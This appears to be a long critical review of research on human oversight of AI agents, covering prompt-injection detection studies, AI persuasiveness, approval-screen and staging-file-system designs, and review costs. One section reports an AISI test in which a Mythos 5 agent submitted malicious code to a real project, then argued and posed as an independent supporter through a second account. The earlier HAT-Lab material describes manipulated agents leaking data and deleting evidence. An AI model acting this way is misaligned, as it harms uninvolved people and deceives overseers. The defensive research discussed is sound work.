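To find out how often people notice this kind of deception, Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace with realistic documents and a working email program. They recruited 329 people online and excluded 26 for rushing, not following instructions or giving poor survey answers. Of the remaining 303, 39.3% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and about half used language models every day.

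Each participant completed three of nine tasks with an agent's help, in a session of about 40 minutes. The introduction encouraged them to concentrate on the work and didn't reveal that the study was about security. The researchers had set up an attack in every task.

| Task | What the manipulated agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Introduced an odd spelling |
| Choose a job candidate | Ranked one candidate too highly |
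| Write a medical report | Overstated a patient's depression score |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged its quality |
| Research a question online | Stopped searching and invented citations |
| Suggest a software library | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book an appointment, then a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking |
| Answer email | Sent private data to an attacker and deleted the messages |
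| Compare transport options | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and in the researchers' own tests the attacks worked 98.9% of the time. Participants later said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing, but counted an attack as identified only if the participant also described how it worked.

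Each participant received one of three warnings. The static warning was a single notice at the start. The persistent warning was a small reminder beside every response from the agent. The interruptive warning was a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

| | Static | Persistent | Interruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed something wrong | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
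| Group size in the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |
| Group size in the methods | 101 | 103 | 99 |

Under the static warning, only 2.7% identified the attack, compared with 17.2% under the interruptive one. (The paper's text calls these two figures perception rates, but its results table gives the higher rates shown above for perception, so they are probably identification rates.)

The two sets of group sizes can't both be right for the analysis. Li and colleagues report an overall noticing rate of 14.1%, which fits the unequal groups. The nearly equal groups would give about 17.8%. They say they assigned the warnings at random and got balanced groups, but they don't explain the sizes in their results. If the assignment wasn't fully random, some of the difference between the warnings could reflect differences between the people who saw them.

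The paper also describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of tasks. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, whereas 47 out of 549 tasks (three per person) does. The other rates are also consistent with shares of tasks. Across all three groups, 85 participants (28%) noticed something wrong, presumably in at least one of their tasks. Describing the 8.6% as a share of participants makes a poor result sound worse than it was.

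HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed attacks, so its results don't mean that people would approve 91.4% of dangerous requests. A participant looking over a finished cover letter has no particular decision to make, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to approve a request. Every task in the study also included an attack, so the results don't show how often people become suspicious when nothing is wrong. For approvals, the 8.6% is more relevant than the 2.7%, because a reviewer can refuse a suspicious action without knowing how the attack worked.

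### Six ways of missing an attack

Li and colleagues describe six patterns of thinking behind the failures.

| Pattern | What people did |
|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrated on finishing the task and paid no attention to security |
| Partial verification | Checked the first few results and trusted the rest |
| Utility override | Accepted security risks because the agent was so useful |
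| Transparency preference | Took a warning as a sign that the system was well made |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumed that an agent that performed well was also safe |
| Vigilance degradation | Became less careful after good experiences |

Reviewers can become less vigilant as they come to rely on a dependable agent (vigilance degradation), much as cockpit studies have found with other dependable systems. Those who do check the agent's work may check only part of it (partial verification) and miss an attack that changes one result and leaves the others correct. Reviewers may also trust an agent's actions because its output is good (algorithmic adherence), but an agent can write an excellent report and still send a copy to the wrong person.

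The evidence for these patterns is mostly participants' comments, and Li and colleagues don't report how common each pattern was. They also propose that the patterns reinforce one another, starting when people discover how useful the agent is and ending when they give up their own judgment. This is plausible, but a single 40-minute session can't show such a progression.

Some of Li and colleagues' other explanations have a similar weakness. Participants who reported low trust in the agent's work on a task noticed 23.2% of the attacks, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. They treat trust during the task as a predictor of noticing, but participants may have lost trust because they had noticed something wrong. Participants' trust in AI before the experiment made almost no difference in the same analysis (8.2% against 8.3%).

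Li and colleagues also conclude that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the severity of the medical attack 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the sample questionnaire describes the manipulation before asking how severe such a problem would be. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants rated the attack after learning about it and may not have considered the task risky while doing it.

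### Why the warnings worked better for some tasks

The static notice had little chance of working, because only 24% of the participants who got it remembered seeing it. The interruptive warning was much harder to miss, but its effect depended on the task.

| Task | Noticed with static warning | Noticed with interruptive warning |
|---|---|---|
| Research a question online | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
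| Compare transport options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answer email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort checking takes. A participant can look over a letter or a search result quickly, but checking a travel comparison or an email's authenticity takes much more work. People who see a warning know when to look, but they still have to find what is wrong.

Missing evidence may explain part of the difference too. The manipulated mail agent deleted the attacker's message and its own reply, so participants who heeded the warning had less to find. In the transport task, participants would have needed to get the competitor's real fare from another source. If so, making checking easier would help in the research task but wouldn't be enough in the email task, where the system would first have to preserve the evidence.

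These comparisons also involve few people. The interruptive group had 60 participants and there were three sets of tasks, so about 20 people would have done each task. The 50% would then be about ten people and the 15% about three.

Every task contained an attack, so the interruptive warning was never a false alarm. A real product would have to recognize suspicious output itself, and false alarms would probably lead people to dismiss the warning. Even without false alarms, people noticed nothing in three-quarters of the tasks.

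Warnings could also backfire. Among participants who missed the attack, those who saw the persistent or interruptive warning often reported trusting AI more afterward. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warning as evidence that someone had thought about safety. If they then looked and found nothing, they could conclude that the safeguards were working.

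Satisfaction is a poor way to judge a warning. Among participants shown the interruptive warning, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who noticed it gave 3.96. However, over 90% of those who noticed an attack under the persistent or interruptive warning said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated attacks, although they didn't test whether the caution lasts or improves decisions.

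### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than other users. They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and assume that the agent produced it honestly. The professionals' detection rates were lower under all three warnings. The task counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and group sizes, assuming three tasks per person.

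| Warning | Technical professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.8% (14 of 207 tasks) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interruptive | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |
| All | 12.3% (44 of 357) | 15.2% (84 of 552) |

The overall gap is 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person completed three tasks and someone who notices one attack may be more likely to notice another. The data are therefore compatible with experts doing worse, the same or slightly better.

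In the two tasks about code, technical professionals noticed problems less often than other users did. None of them noticed when an agent recommended a malicious package, compared with 8.1% of other users, and 9.1% noticed when an agent misjudged a candidate's code, compared with 13.5% of the others. Li and colleagues don't report how many people these percentages represent, but the groups were small enough that one or two people could change the figures considerably. They gave the code tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the "other users" may have included experienced programmers.

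They also cite education as support, because participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. This difference is larger and statistically significant, but a graduate degree may be in a field unrelated to software. It is safer to conclude only that technical expertise gave no visible protection in HAT-Lab. Even if programmers do no worse than anyone else, this matters to companies that rely on them to supervise coding agents.

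### How persuasive are current models?

HAT-Lab's agents mostly presented manipulated results without arguing for them. A compromised agent could also try to talk a doubtful reviewer into approving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, funded the study. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people discussed either a policy question or a donation to charity, and weren't told whether their partner was a model or a human persuader.

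On a 100-point scale, models changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

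The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted the models to short messages at human speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most approval requests are also short, which limits an agent's opportunity to persuade, but a reviewer who asks the agent why an action is necessary and keeps discussing it gives the agent more opportunity.

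People could hardly tell when their partner was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If this holds for reviewers, an agent's detailed explanation could make an action seem safer whether or not the details are true.

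The persuasion results are harder to apply. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and participants talked with them for a median of 10 to 14 minutes, far longer than most people spend on an approval request. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale can't be converted into a probability of approving a command. Many policy claims also concern facts that an ordinary person doesn't know, whereas a user can often recognize a false statement about their own project. Giving away part of a £1 bonus also has much smaller consequences than letting an agent send company records.

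When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't protect a reviewer, because an approval takes effect at once and an attacker needs the reviewer to believe the agent only until then.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an agent tried and failed to get a real person to approve malicious code. AISI was testing whether models could obtain protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions.

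In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project, whose maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept) had nothing to do with the test. The agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would help it take control of a system in the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw the code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code and argued with him in public. It then used a second account, which it had also created, to pose as an independent supporter.

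Demir didn't realize that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies from both accounts made him start to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox and used Claude to help assess it, which confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considered the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance and not on a reliable technical barrier.

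This case shows that an agent's social pressure can fail, but it doesn't show how often. The conditions were also unusual, and AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Later tests suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they try such an attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript with several models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

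Demir and the maintainer had several advantages over someone approving their own agent's action. The change came from a stranger's account, as a phishing message does. The harmful code was in the proposal itself, where anyone could inspect it, and Demir could test it safely without relying on anything the two accounts had said. A user whose agent asks to send report.csv may have no one else to warn them, and can't send the file to the auditor as a test and then take it back.

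## Can a better-designed approval step improve decisions?

A user deciding whether to send report.csv needs to know that the file holds raw invoice rows and that the original instruction allowed only totals. The approval screen could show both facts. Alternatively, the agent could change files provisionally, so that the user can inspect the results before they become permanent. Researchers have built both designs but have tested only the approval screen on people.

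### An approval screen that connects the steps

Hossain and colleagues call their screen the Cumulative Consent Ledger. They designed it around four principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original instruction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient that the harness will use, and the system checks again if any of them change after the review, much as EffectGuard rechecks an action's effects.
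- Compose the consequence. A single statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter to it.
- Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

For the invoices, the text above the buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It then says the file would go to the approved auditor. It doesn't identify a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the description with the "summary totals only" restriction.

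The statement comes from a monitor that runs outside the agent. A recorder logs each call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects. Whenever a call reads, copies, transforms or shares a file, the monitor updates a graph showing which files came from which. If the agent makes a new file $z'$ after reading files $z_1,\dots,z_k$, the new file inherits all their origins:

$$\mathcal{L}(z')\supseteq\mathcal{L}(z_1)\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

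Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of sources behind a file. The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Sources alone wouldn't be enough to decide the invoice case, since a file of totals also comes from the invoice rows. The monitor also needs to track what the agent did with the rows, such as copying or totaling them.

Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's policy. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The design assumes that an attacker can plant text for the agent to read but can't alter the policy or the record.

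### What 80 reviewers decided

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also had the user's instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log, arranged according to the four principles.

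After two practice requests, each participant answered 12 more, for 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and half were malicious. The agent had taken up to 12 steps before each request.

| | Conventional | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
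| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Reviewers with the ledger approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those with the conventional screen, but they took twice as long and refused more harmless requests. Part of the drop in unsafe approvals came from greater caution, and the rest came from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. Pooling each group's answers gives a $d'$, which measures that ability, of about 1.3 for the conventional screen and 1.8 for the ledger. If $d'$ had stayed at 1.3, the extra refusals would have lowered the unsafe approval rate only to about 43%.

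The ledger's users also had more facts in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the ledger's design works. Comparing the ledger with the log is a better test because both contain the same facts, so any real difference in results must come from how the screen presents them.

Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have helped a lot, made no difference or done slight harm. The results for comprehension and legitimate approvals are also compatible with no effect. The evidence that the ledger made decisions faster is a little stronger. The estimated reduction is 5.4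 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points with the log, which is most of the total drop of 30.8 points. A product could therefore get much of the benefit by showing the user's instruction and the agent's history, without building the ledger. The log screen introduced the instruction and the history together, so the study can't separate their effects. Quoting the instruction is much simpler than recording the history, so it would be useful to know how much it achieves alone.

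The ledger's apparent advantage wasn't limited to the cumulative violations it was meant to expose:

| Kind of unsafe request | Approved with log | Approved with ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Any violation in a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that depends on several linked steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

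The rows overlap and the numbers are small, but the last row is concerning because it covers the cases in which a reviewer most needs help connecting the steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. The ledger might also help more in long sessions than it did here. Real sessions can involve hundreds of steps, and a log of that length would be far harder to read than one with 12 entries.

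These rates are unlikely to hold in daily use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. If they did hold, and 5 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, reviewers using the ledger would stop one or two more of those five than reviewers using the conventional screen, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests.

### Can the monitor find the violations?

The participants saw only correct statements. In a real product, the monitor would have to produce each statement itself, and a violation it missed would not appear on the screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately on 120 unsafe and 120 harmless actions, scripted from 24 pairs of scenarios they hadn't used during development.

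The monitor flagged 107 of the unsafe actions (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the links between files it caught 48, and without any memory of earlier steps it caught 16. When it no longer compared actions with the user's policy, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alerts as the full version, so warning about sensitive actions in general is a poor substitute for checking them against the user's own restriction.

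It also caught fewer when the attacks used a strategy adapted to it (60 of the 80) or when parts of the record were missing (51). Such gaps are likely in practice, because many tools don't report everything they do.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions by itself. They ran two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 120 malicious tasks each. Blocking reduced the number of unsafe actions the models carried out from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, respectively. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When records were missing and the monitor blocked every "unknown", only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed.

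They suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person instead. This would save the reviewer's attention for actions the software can't settle, but the screen can show the least evidence about those actions. They also don't know how reviewers respond when the ledger's statement is wrong or incomplete, and they say this needs to be studied next.

### Letting the agent work on changes that can be undone

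In current agents, the most common form of confirmation is for the user to check the finished result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, moves this check earlier, before file changes become permanent.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk, and every program the agent starts has to go through it. When a program edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged and stores the change separately, which is called staging. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened, so it can test edited code and keep working. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits the changes, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

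YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the changes look wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still find out what went wrong.

For actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret, YoloFS uses what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. When a program tries to use a file that the user has marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user its name, the file's location and the operation. The user can answer just this once or save a rule for the file or folder. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the request.

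In the "cargo build" example, YoloFS would not ask the user to approve the build itself. It would ask when the malicious library's script tried to read the SSH key, and that request is much easier to judge than a routine build command. It would hold the script's change to the shell settings in staging. The agent could then notice both events, return to the previous snapshot and look for another library.

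Version control offers some of the same protection. However, Git, the most common system, covers only project files the user has chosen to track, and an agent can delete the Git history.

### Hidden damage and routine file work

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, one code formatter also deleted documentation. Some commands ran a readable script, while others ran a compiled program whose source the agent couldn't read.

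| Agent | Damage took effect | Asked the user first | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | Undid the damage in 8 tasks, left it staged in 3 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | None |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | None |
| Copilot CLI | 10 | 1 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | Failed to run the command in 2 tasks |

Codex asked to run the command outside the sandbox, but its requests didn't reveal the damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

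With YoloFS, Claude Code needed no special instructions to look for damage. In one task, it saw that a code-checking tool had deleted two files, decided this was unusual and restored the earlier state. In the three tasks where it accepted the damage, the changes seemed to be part of the job. For instance, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source code but took this for normal deployment behaviour.

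YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject, but no user took part, and a program answered the permission requests. The test therefore shows that a person could have prevented the damage, but not that they would have. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss defects in finished code, but a missing source folder should be easier to spot than a faulty calculation, at least in these projects, which had 10 to 41 lines of code. When Zhong and colleagues measured YoloFS's speed on the much larger Linux kernel, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, far too many to check one by one.

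The agent was also trying to help the user in all 11 tasks. An agent influenced by a prompt injection might not undo damage that the attacker wanted. Its changes would stay in staging, but its explanation of them could mislead the user at the final review.

Zhong and colleagues then ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching files. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced its requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Requests fell from 0.8 per task to none inside the project folder, but only from 1.1 to 0.9 outside it. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests per task by using its sandbox.

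These figures leave out the final review, where YoloFS moves much of the user's work. The program answering the requests also chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, which people may not do. The version of Claude Code in the test asked about most shell commands, so the comparison doesn't show how many requests YoloFS would save in today's auto mode.

### What staging can't undo

Staging deals with overwritten and deleted files, which made up 44% and 39% of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents and attacks. The other 17% was leaked secrets, which staging can't take back.

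YoloFS therefore has to stop programs from reading the secret, but its rules cover a file whichever program opens it. If a developer allows Git to use an SSH key and chooses not to be asked again, a malicious build script can read the key too. By default, programs can also read files inside the project without permission, and developers often keep passwords there.

YoloFS cannot undo effects outside the file system. If the assistant emailed report.csv before the final review, discarding the staged file would not remove the auditor's copy. The same is true of payments, public posts and changes to an online database. A harness could stage changes to files and use a ledger-style request for anything that leaves the computer, but neither team tested that combination.

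### Faster reviews and false confidence

A final review protects the user only if people can find errors in finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make errors easier to find in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

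The existing record was long and tiring to read. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of the six participants affected noticed the guess.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared three ways of summarizing the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result, since an agent can plan sensible steps and still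 carry one out badly.

The final design linked the checklist to the full record. In the last study, participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary record | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
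| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design didn't help participants catch more wrong answers. Participants using it made two more correct judgments, both by accepting right answers that people using the ordinary record had rejected. The biggest change was that people felt more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

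The checklist may have caused the false confidence. It put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record described as complete, even if the record was wrong. The ledger removes this source of error by taking its facts from an independent recorder. Ledger users' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did, but the ledger statements they relied on were always true.

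In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied widely. Developers therefore can't judge a review screen by how confident its users feel. The same problem arose with HAT-Lab's warnings.

### Watching an agent use a website

Users can also supervise a browser agent as it works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web page designs that manipulate visitors ("dark patterns"), such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing another eight. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns, but the researchers didn't tell participants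 that the study was about dark patterns.

People generally did better when supervising. They avoided the pre-ticked box in 80% of cases, compared with 33% when working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so many of the differences on individual tasks could be due to chance.

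The agent deserves much of the credit. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates when people supervised it:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pre-ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
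| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

These five averaged about 54% with supervision and 33% without. If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people let the manipulation through nearly half the time when the decision was theirs.

Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They also reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. Several ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

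Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. They didn't test this design. If the agent wrote the list itself, the list could falsely reassure people, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' check marks did. An independent recorder could confirm which parts of a page the agent had opened, but not whether it had understood them.

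## What does human review cost, and when is it worth the cost?

Better approval screens can take longer to read. The ledger by Hossain and colleagues roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16.3 seconds to 33.2. Approval requests also interrupt other work, keep the agent waiting and lead people to refuse harmless actions. Somebody may still have to review the finished work, and it may not be the person who answered the requests. For example, a developer answers requests from their own agent, but a colleague may have to read the code it produces.

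### Reading and refusing requests

Anthropic writes that approval requests require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions every day. At 100 requests a day, reviews take 27 minutes if each lasts 16.3 seconds, or 55 minutes if each lasts 33.2 seconds. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the developer's time costs $45 or $92 a day.

The true totals could be higher or lower. A few very slow decisions would raise the average, and therefore the total, without changing the median. The totals could be lower because the study's participants were there to answer requests, whereas a user who has stopped reading can answer in a second or two, as many people did with Chrome's most common SSL warning. At two seconds each, 100 requests take just over three minutes. A very low total time may therefore mean that users are answering requests without reviewing them.

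People also refused 8.3% of the harmless requests with the conventional screen and 14.2% with the ledger. If nearly all of the 100 daily requests are harmless, that is about 8 or 14 unnecessary refusals a day. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all requests, so in practice the number may be closer to three. A refusal does little harm if the agent quickly finds another way to do the same thing, but much more if the agent gives up on the right approach and the user has to work out why.

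### Interruptions and waiting

A developer who stops other work to review an action also has to find their place again afterward. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes an experiment by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University, who interrupted people during a simple seven-step computer task. Even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal to complete the next step.

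Researchers disagree about the overall effect of interruptions. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster and equally well, but with more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Conard and Marsh, in *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, studied 110 undergraduates and found that they took longer when interrupted but reported no more stress or pressure.

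In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018), a survey of software developers about switching tasks, 36% said that losing focus lowered their performance, and 28% said that the benefits of switching often didn't justify the time it took. These are opinions about moving between whole tasks, which is more disruptive than answering a short approval request.

None of these studies measured approval requests, so there is no good estimate of how many seconds to add to the 16.3. Vendors don't seem to have published one either. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared five widely used coding agents and found no public documentation of a meaningful interruption cost for any of them.

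An agent that needs approval has to wait while the user is busy or away, so a decision that takes 16 seconds can delay it for an hour if the user has gone to lunch. The delay matters only if someone needs the result sooner or the agent could have done more in the meantime. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An unanswered approval request at 10:05 could have stopped it for the whole night.

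Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under Claude Code's previous default. This figure doesn't measure how much more useful work Claude does.

### Who reviews the extra code?

When agents produce more work, people have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

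| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

He et al. say that the load per reviewer doubled, but they appear to have divided all pull requests, including those no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. Because the share of pull requests with a human review fell, the number of reviewed pull requests per reviewer probably rose by a factor of about 1.6. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

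Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, 90% of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit (the first saved version of the change). That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through this kind of review.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. One measure, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, fell slightly. But developers usually undo a change because they have noticed a problem, so this measure would miss a security weakness that nobody has found. A reviewer may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools and pushed hard for their use, so the increase in review work may be smaller at other companies.

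Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to this company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged pull requests written by agents in popular open-source projects. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer had either given feedback that the agent acted on or fixed the code themselves. The study had no data on how long this took.

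They also inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear agent failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were duplicates, out of date or unsuitable for similar reasons. These still took reviewers' time, even though the code may have been fine.

Some teams avoid the work of human review by skipping it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, mostly in established public projects. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author.

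### Does removing the requests increase output?

Anthropic, the vendor, reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs". This observation doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic doesn't explain in the article who the comparison group was, and people chose whether to use auto mode, so those who chose it may already have been more productive or have relied more heavily on agents.

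A study by He and colleagues shows how large such differences can be. Early adopters at their company produced far more pull requests than their coworkers even before they started using AI, by nearly two standard deviations. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone. Average output at the company rose 2.09 times, but they attribute an increase of only about 1.46 times to AI use. Anthropic's 25% could also shrink or disappear after a similar adjustment.

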